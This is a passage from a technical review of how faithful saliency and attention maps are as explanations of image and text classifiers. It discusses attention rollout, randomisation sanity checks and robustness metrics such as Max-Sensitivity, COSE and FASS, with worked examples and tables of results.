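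Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in one group of models, which combined sentence vectors, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the documents in each of four data sets. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. Ranking weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often required fewer removals than ranking them by size. This was true for more than half of the documents in 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

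In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their simpler model. Each attention weight applies to a position in the text, but after an LSTM has run, the vector at that position also contains information from other words.

### The weights belong to a model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new attention weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, which the model reduces to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

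Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted every word equally. On news topics, the F1 score (an accuracy measure) barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. It fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They dropped the news data because when equal weights do just as well, a search for alternative weights that don't harm performance is bound to succeed.

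They then trained a whole network to produce different weights with the same outputs, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures how far the new network's outputs are from the original's, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training a new network this way was harder than changing the attention weights for one text at a time, but it worked. For film reviews, one such network had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original attention weights, close to the maximum of 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905.

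Finally, they gave the different weights to a small network that processes each word separately, and trained it to classify with them. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights given to the small network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
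| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were more useful to another network than the alternative weights, which mostly didn't help. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. They were right, but as with ROAR, the words that help a new network may not be the ones the original network relied on.

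### What "explanation" has to mean

A small example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose three words have $\theta \cdot h_t$ values of 2, 2 and −1, and attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. Swapping the first two weights leaves the sum at 1.7, but the first word now contributes 0.2 and the second 1.6.

If an explanation is a record of how the model computed its output, the swap doesn't show that the original weights are unfaithful to the model, because the model did take most of its total from the first word. Jain and Wallace's argument relies on a stronger definition, in which a heat map that highlights a word implies that the output would have been different had the model weighted other words instead. The swap shows that this implication is false. People often read heat maps this way, so the warning is justified.

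Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides "an" explanation, not "the" explanation. They argue that if a plausible explanation is enough, the existence of other explanations is no objection, but then people have to judge whether the explanation is plausible. Neither team collected such judgments. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their own alternative networks are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

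Serrano and Smith's argument depends least on definitions, because they treat the weights as a ranking, which fails if another ranking finds a smaller set of vectors that changes the decision. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses the question mathematically, noting that the opposing papers by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter rely mainly on experiments. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist.

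### Attention rollout

The mixing of information is a bigger problem in vision transformers because every layer mixes the patches again. By the last layer, the vector at a patch's position may contain little information from that patch. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, a method developed for text that is meant to trace the weights back to the input.

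Each layer adds the result of its attention step to the vector it started with. If $W$ is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and $V$ holds the vectors, a simplified layer computes $V + WV = (I + W)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that each row sums to one gives

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers. Take a class token, a boat patch and a water patch, in that order, and two layers. Suppose the attention weights in the first layer, rounded, are

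$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, only the class token's row matters for the label. Let it be (0, 0.8, 0.2), which becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) after the adjustment. Multiplying this row by $A_1$ gives

$$0.5\,(0.5,\, 0.25,\, 0.25) + 0.4\,(0,\, 0.5,\, 0.5) + 0.1\,(0,\, 0,\, 1) = (0.25,\, 0.325,\, 0.425)$$

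The last layer's attention map gives the boat a weight of 0.8 and the water 0.2, but attention rollout gives the water the higher score. After the first layer, half of the vector at the boat's position comes from the water, so the last layer's large weight on that position is partly a weight on the water.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank and recorded how much the output changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a larger sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They cautioned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

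### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the attention weights. In the example, suppose each unit of the boat patch adds 2 to the score for "boat" and each unit of the water patch subtracts 1. Even if the layers mixed the patches exactly as rollout assumes, the boat would contribute 0.325 × 2 = 0.65 and the water 0.425 × (−1) = −0.425. Rollout marks the water as more important without showing that it counts against the label. For the label "lake", the signs might be reversed, but the map would be the same.

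These signs and sizes depend on the value vectors and on later layers, including the one that computes the class scores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes this criticism and adds that rollout often highlights irrelevant patches. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes its rollout scores as a summary of the attention weights, not of how the network's internal vectors change.

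Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of a class score with respect to that weight makes the explanation specific to the class. In the simple attention layer described at the start, cell $l$ contributes $a_l\,(w_c \cdot v_l)$ to the score for class $c$, so the gradient with respect to $a_l$ is $w_c \cdot v_l$, and the product is exactly the cell's contribution. In a deep transformer, the product only approximates the contribution. The method also relies on varying each weight by itself, which Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to.

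Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. They start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and pass it back through every layer, including those that rollout skips, while keeping the total constant. This gives each attention weight in block $b$ a relevance $R^{(b)}$. They multiply it by the gradient, keep the positive part and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+\Big]$$

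They then multiply these matrices across blocks, as in rollout. The map is now class-specific, which alone can improve its score on a deletion test that tracks one class's probability, as the results on breast scans suggested.

### Accurate models that point to the wrong segment

None of these experiments had a ground truth. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) designed a task, selective dependence classification, that comes close to having one. Each input is a mosaic of $m$ segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the rest, the background, are drawn without regard to the label. The training data include the labels but not the position of the foreground.

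Their model has a focus network $f$, which scores each segment, and a classification network $g$, which receives the weighted average:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_m)\big), \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(g\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j x_j\Big)\Big)$$

Interpretability here is the share of mosaics in which $f$ scores the foreground segment highest. This measure is better than comparing a map with a human-drawn outline of the object, because the background contains no information about the label. A model that classifies accurately must therefore be using the foreground somehow, and a map that highlights the background instead is misleading about the model.

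Pandey and colleagues trained models on mosaics of nine points in a plane and found three ways for an accurate model to focus wrongly:

- **The focus network treats one class as background.** It scores two of the three foreground classes above the background and the other below it. The weighted average for that class still looks different from the other two, so the classifier recognises it. Accuracy was 100% and correct focus about 67%, although a simple focus network that gets every case right exists.
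- **The focus network is too simple.** No straight line separates foreground from background, but a wrong focus network and a classifier adapted to it still reached 100% accuracy together, again with about 67% correct focus.
- **The classifier is too powerful.** It can read the label from an equal average of all nine segments, so training puts little pressure on the focus network to improve. Correct focus was about 70%.

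They then built mosaics of nine small photographs from CIFAR-10, with a car, plane or bird as the foreground. They also tried attention functions meant to concentrate the weights on fewer segments. Sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero, spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of the squares, and hard attention passes on only one segment. The model averaged either the photographs themselves or feature vectors from the focus network. The table gives accuracy and correct focus in percent:

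| Attention | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: focus | Features: accuracy | Features: focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Softmax with a penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that sparsity-encouraging methods help, but the results are mixed. The penalty concentrated the weights but did not improve focus. Spherical softmax improved focus even with features, where its weights were no more concentrated than ordinary softmax's. On another set of artificial points, sparsemax made almost no difference.

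Hard attention on those points reportedly had 97% accuracy with 12% correct focus, which is hard to believe. A classifier that receives only a background segment has to guess among three classes, so its accuracy should be about 12% + 88%/3, or 41%. The paper may have computed one of the two figures differently.

Real photographs rarely have one segment that determines the label and others that are irrelevant to it, as the example of boats and water shows. But the task shows that high accuracy isn't evidence that attention is on the right segment, even when only one segment determines the label.

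### Filtered attention and human gaze

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tried to improve rollout by removing noise. Rollout averages the heads before multiplying across layers, so a head with a clear pattern can disappear among flat ones. Their method, RFEM, computes a separate rollout for each head. In each one, it keeps only values at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean and sets them to 1. It then sums the heads, weighting each by its highest value. A class-specific version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients.

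They scored the maps on two data sets that record where people looked. MexCulture has eye-tracking data for 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, recorded while people identified the architectural style. SALICON contains everyday scenes, and people moved a mouse pointer over each picture as a substitute for gaze. The team used 1,000 SALICON images. The table shows each map's correlation with the human data (higher is better) and its deletion area (lower is better). SAW is rollout with gradient-weighted attention, and AttnLRP is a recent form of relevance propagation for transformers.

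| Map | MexCulture: gaze | MexCulture: deletion | SALICON: pointer | SALICON: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.550 | 0.324 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.323 | 0.603 | 0.323 |
| SAW | 0.458 | 0.296 | 0.641 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.676 | 0.321 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.630 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.312 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.414 | 0.630 | 0.324 |

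Filtering improved both rollout and SAW on every measure in the table, though often only slightly. The gaze correlations on MexCulture vary a lot between images, with standard deviations of about 0.16. On SALICON, all seven maps have almost the same deletion areas, but their correlations with people's pointer movements differ clearly.

Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with people should come before other criteria because people read the maps. But agreement with gaze measures plausibility, so the misleading hull map would score well even though the classifier recognised boats by the water. Measures of agreement with people can also conflict. On SALICON, AttnLRP had the second-highest correlation, but it got 0.494 (chance is 0.5) on a test of whether its scores separate the most-viewed pixels from the rest.

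Speed is one practical answer to Bastings and Filippova. In the study, Rollout took 0.011 seconds per image and RFEM 0.012, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP and 0.182 for Chefer and colleagues' method.

### Are maps closer to the computation more faithful?

Attention maps are intuitively appealing as explanations because they show numbers that the model used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) turns this intuition into a testable claim called the native-readout hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, under a given test, a map will be more faithful the closer its method is to the model's own decision mechanism. The paper counts rollout as native because it reads the attention matrices directly, and Grad-CAM as more distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

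They trained four classifiers to recognise defect patterns on wafer maps, which are small pictures of silicon discs that mark each chip as working or defective. ViT-Tiny is an ordinary vision transformer. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps a spatial grid and has no class token, so they used Grad-CAM for it, as they did for the two convolutional networks. They also ran RISE on all four. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better, for 198 wafer maps and for 200 photographs of defective products from the MVTec AD data set.

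| Classifier and its own map | Wafers, zero fill | Wafers, blur | Wafers, RISE with zero fill | Products, own map | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

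With the zero fill, rollout did far better than Grad-CAM, which did no better than a random order on the two convolutional networks. A random order scored 0.480 on ViT-Tiny, close to the 0.498 and 0.508 on the convolutional networks, so rollout's lead does not come from ViT-Tiny being easier to disrupt. The lead also remained on the 140 wafers that all four models classified correctly.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing maps of the same ViT-Tiny design. Over three training runs, rollout averaged 0.211, the last layer's attention 0.367, and Grad-CAM 0.492. Jia and colleagues infer that direct access to the attention weights and combining all the layers both help. The Grad-CAM result needs caution, though, because the paper includes a completely blank Grad-CAM map for this model. If many of the tested maps were blank, we can learn little from the score about distance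 from the computation. On the breast scans, however, class-specific Grad-CAM clearly beat rollout for a single transformer-based classifier.

RISE is a more serious problem for the hypothesis because it beat every native map on the wafers without using anything from inside the model. Jia and colleagues therefore limit their claim to which pairings of model and method work well, and do not say that native maps are the best available. RISE again had the advantage of hiding pixels in the same way as the test.

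Rollout has no lead when the blur is used instead of the zero fill. Jia and colleagues prefer the zero fill for wafers because the area outside the disc is already zero, while a blur may leave traces of a defect. But zeros inside the disc make holes that no real wafer has. Changing defective chips to working ones would remove the evidence and leave an ordinary-looking wafer, but neither fill does this.

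On the product photographs, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four native maps but the best overlap with the actual defects. Its overlap was 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. The team used models pretrained on ImageNet and trained each only once, so several things could explain the reversal.

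## Randomising the model and slightly changing the image

Attention maps, unlike post-hoc maps, come directly from a model's computation, but both should change when the model changes. The edge filter in the ROAR experiments fails this requirement because it uses only the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for finding saliency methods that behave like edge filters.

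### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first check gradually replaces what a network has learned with random numbers:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Give the layer nearest the output random weights and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

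Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. For the second check, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST or Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They measured similarity in four ways:

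- the rank correlation between the two maps' scores
- the same correlation after dropping the minus signs
- SSIM, or structural similarity, which compares the averages, variation and patterns of small areas in two images
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

On all four measures, the similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from these two methods barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomised. For an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for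 a trained network and a completely random one.

Adebayo and colleagues explained how an untrained network can produce a sensible-looking map. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which nearby units are active. Those units behave alike across a uniform area such as a clear sky, but not at an edge. Edges therefore stand out in the map even when the filter is random.

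### Signs, noise and thresholds

Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and for the simpler gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. An invented example shows why. Four pixels have values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the trained network's gradient is 1 at each, so the map is also 1, 2, 4, 8. Randomising the weights changes the gradients to 1, −1, 1, −1 and the map to 1, −2, 4, −8. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if the minus signs are ignored and −0.4 if they are kept. The signed correlation averages zero over all 16 patterns of signs.

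Much the same happened with Inception v3. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, and the correlation without signs reflected this, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at once. Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented Integrated Gradients, replied that their method passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs. They have a good case, since the sign shows whether a pixel counts for or against the label, but a user would still see the bird in a heat map without signs.

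Noise can also produce a pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from the formula for SSIM, which for maps 1 and 2 can be written as

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2 m_1 m_2 + a)\,(2 v_{12} + b)}{(m_1^2 + m_2^2 + a)\,(v_1 + v_2 + b)}$$

Here $m$ is a map's average within a small area, $v$ is its variance there, $v_{12}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $a$ and $b$ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the SSIM is close to zero. A program that generated new random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

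Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation check with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in the deletion test, though they had done worse in the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that deletion has its own faults, so this result doesn't settle which methods are better. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass.

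Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, point out that the original checks had no threshold, which a yes-or-no test needs. They suggest counting a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99, a figure based on how people rate the quality of copied images. This is very lenient, because a map with an SSIM of 0.98 would pass even though people would rate it a good copy on the same scale.

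### How much should the map change?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the checks because of the task, not because it ignores the model. The checks assume that a trained and a random network should have different maps, but an MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit.

They designed tasks in which the two networks should rely on different features. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained the network to classify whether a picture was complete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. They also paired ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso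 for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the check no longer distinguished the two methods.

Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, and their network for the paired photographs was only about 77% accurate. Even so, the examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, though they don't make its maps more useful for the bone X-ray.

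Randomising from the output downwards raises a further problem, because the lower layers stay trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether it is trained or random. A faithful map should therefore show the lake as unimportant both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues found this when they randomised the upper layers of a VGG network. Lakes, grass and skin stayed unimportant, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed important.

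Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose a random unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and each strong one is ten times as large as each weak one. Binder and colleagues' formula gives the chance that the weak signals together contribute at least as much as the strong ones, when the strong ones' contribution is positive:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan 10}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

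In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores and relevance maps both stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Because the scores had changed so little, a completely different map would have misrepresented the model.

### Two revised checks

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the weight check in two ways. Its Smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes much of the map's noise. It also randomises from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers don't preserve the old structure.

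The Efficient version does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes the entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map after randomising the whole network. A faithful map should become more disordered, which gives a positive score. Pure noise is equally disordered before and after, so it scores about zero. But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map, so the score would also be zero if randomisation moved a bright patch from the hull of a boat to the sky.

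Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and a random map on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and ImageNet. With the Smooth version, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, mostly because gradient methods did worse. The Efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, which reverses the best-known result of 2018. In some settings it also ranked the random map above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins.

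They then measured how reliable the checks were. A reliable check should give similar scores and rankings after minor changes to the image or model, and different ones after disruptive changes. The best check in each of 16 settings was one of the two new versions. But each new version did worse than the original check in four settings, and no version scored above 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

The outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test. If every method passes, the test can't help anyone choose between them.

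### What a pass or a fail means

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and output the noise as a map would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore concludes too much from its result. It randomised a vision transformer with built-in maps, found little similarity between the maps from before and after, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

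Researchers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores, instead of only the chosen one, to make the labels compete for pixels. With this change, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass. According to the paper, the change may also improve the maps, but passing the checks can't confirm that.

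A method fails this test when the chosen measure finds little difference between its maps for a trained network and its maps for a randomised one. The method may ignore the weights, the randomised network may respond to the same regions, or the preprocessing may have hidden the difference. In any of these cases, a user can't rely on the maps to notice that the randomised network has learned nothing.

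A vision transformer computes its attention weights before the output layer, so randomising only that layer scrambles the predicted labels but leaves ordinary attention maps unchanged. These maps still depend on all the trained weights in the earlier layers, but they fail this step because they are class-agnostic.

Neither check compares two trained networks that use different evidence, which is the comparison that matters for the boat classifiers. A method could easily produce different maps for a trained network and a random one, and still highlight the hull for the classifier that relies on the water.

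### Max-Sensitivity and the constant map

Tests of robustness keep the model and change the image. Attackers can alter a photograph imperceptibly so that its map changes drastically while the label stays the same, and such a map is hard to trust. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined Max-Sensitivity as the largest change in the map that any small change to the image can cause:

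$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

$\Phi(f,x)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $f$, and $r$ limits the size of the change to the image. A lower Max-Sensitivity is better. In practice, researchers try a sample of nearby images, which may miss the one that changes the map most. They also have to put the maps on a common scale, since dividing every score in the maps by ten divides Max-Sensitivity by ten.

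A method that returns the same map for every image has a Max-Sensitivity of zero, because $\Phi(f,y)$ and $\Phi(f,x)$ are identical. This is the best possible value, and the map could be a bright spot in the middle of the frame or the word "boat". Yeh and colleagues pointed this out themselves, and they paired the measure with one for faithfulness, called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top \Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

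Here $I$ is a substantial random change to the image. The first term is the change in output that the map predicts, and the rest is the actual change. A constant map generally predicts badly. However, the evaluator has to choose $I$, much like the fill in deletion, and different choices favour different methods.

### COSE: change when the prediction changes

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combined two requirements in one score. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps before and after a change to the image that leaves the prediction the same. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction differs, either because the image has changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the model's training. COSE is their harmonic mean:

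$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A constant map has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so its COSE is zero. Fresh noise also scores close to zero, because it is sensitive but has little consistency.

Daroya and colleagues changed images only in ways the models had been trained on, such as flips, small rotations, blur and different contrast, and they did not use random weights. When they flipped or rotated an image, they undid the change on its map before comparing the maps. They tested seven methods on 40 combinations of eight kinds of model and five data sets. The table gives COSE in percent, and its last column covers one network on the CUB-200 bird photographs. BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients that follow different paths to the image. LIME fits a simple linear model to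 the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the image.

| Method | Overall | Birds, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66 | 44.01 |
| BlurIG | 63.23 | 58.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33 | 60.05 |
| LIME | 60.11 | 55.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94 | 52.38 |
| Guided IG | 54.73 | 56.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59 | 40.74 |

Grad-CAM had the highest score in 65% of the combinations, but it came second to last for this network on the birds. Daroya and colleagues think this is because it marks broad areas, which change little when the model switches between similar species. They treat this as a weakness of Grad-CAM, but a classifier may tell two species apart by the colour of the wing, and then a faithful map should mark the wing for both.

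COSE can also give a high score to a useless method. A program that prints one fixed random pattern for each predicted label would score nearly perfectly on changes in contrast, because the pattern would stay the same whenever the label did and change completely whenever the label changed. The pattern would still show nothing about where the evidence is.

### Counting only preserved predictions

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) also discarded cases where the label changed, because a different prediction may need a different explanation. They tested four methods on four classifiers, including a vision transformer, with about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. They altered each image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, 50% more brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression.

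For each remaining pair of maps, they averaged three measures:

$$\mathrm{FASS} = \tfrac{1}{3}(S + R + J)$$

$S$ is SSIM, and $R$ is the rank correlation rescaled to between 0 and 1. $J$ is the number of positions among the 100 highest scores in both maps, divided by the number among the 100 highest in at least one map. GradientSHAP is a method related to Integrated Gradients that samples points along the path.

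| Method | S, ImageNet | R, ImageNet | J, ImageNet | FASS, ImageNet | FASS, CIFAR-10 | FASS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three data sets. The separate measures are more informative than the combined score. Integrated Gradients' overlap of 0.060 means it kept only about 11 of its top 100 positions, while Grad-CAM kept about 48. The rescaled correlation makes maps look more similar than they are, because two unrelated maps get 0.5. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.21.

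The filter removed most of the data. On average, the label stayed the same 34.5% of the time with noise and 30.9% with rotation, but only 1.0% with compression, 0.8% with extra brightness and 0.1% with the shift. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes, with an average score of 0.497, disturb maps more than changes in colour or brightness, which average 0.557. They acknowledge that this mainly compares rotation with noise.

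These survival rates are surprisingly low, since a good classifier seldom changes its label after a 20-pixel shift. One reason is that the team did not train the classifiers for CIFAR-10 or COCO. The figures also conflict. The paper gives an average survival rate of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest rates it lists for the five changes average 40.8%.

The comparison also favours coarse maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that rotating or shifting an image puts the two maps out of alignment, but unlike Daroya and colleagues, they describe no step that realigns them. If a boat moves 20 pixels to the right, a faithful map should move with it, but here it loses points for doing so. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM's maps often have only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift affects them less. A constant map would get a perfect score because the suite has no measure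 like COSE's sensitivity. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do state that a stable map can be consistently wrong.

### An unstable map of an unstable model

Even when the label stays the same, a faithful map may have to change. Suppose a classifier's score for "boat" is whichever is larger, the evidence from the water, $w$, or the evidence from the hull, $h$:

$$S_{\text{boat}} = \max(w, h)$$

In one photograph, $w$ is 0.50 and $h$ is 0.49. The gradient is 1 for the water and 0 for the hull, because only a change in the water would affect the score. A slightly brighter copy of the photograph raises $h$ to 0.51. The score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the gradient is now 0 for the water and 1 for the hull. Both maps correctly describe how the classifier responds to tiny changes. The switch would still count as a large fault under Max-Sensitivity, and filtering by label would not remove it.

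Averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies would produce a stable map that gives the water and the hull about half the importance each. Yeh and colleagues proved that such smoothing lowers Max-Sensitivity and, under certain conditions, infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging can also make a map much less faithful. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the real conflict is between describing the model at one image and describing it across the surrounding images. The half-and-half map summarises the surrounding images well, but at the original photograph it gives the hull half the importance even though a tiny change to the hull would have no effect.

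The sudden switch is a property of the classifier, so another remedy is to train a smoother one. Yeh and colleagues also tried to make gradient maps more stable and more faithful through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. This is an option only for someone who can change the model, and the resulting maps explain the new model, not the original.

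## Scoring a map against a known location

Other tests compare the map with a region that researchers already believe to be relevant. Unlike deletion, retraining and randomisation, they alter neither the image nor the model. In photographs, the region is usually an object that people have outlined, while in artificial images the designers can decide in advance where the evidence will be.

### Pointing at the object

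Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to test how well a classifier trained only on labels can locate objects. A program finds the highest-scoring pixel in the map and counts a hit if it lies inside the marked region. For $N$ images with maps $S_i$ and marked regions $A_i$, the score is

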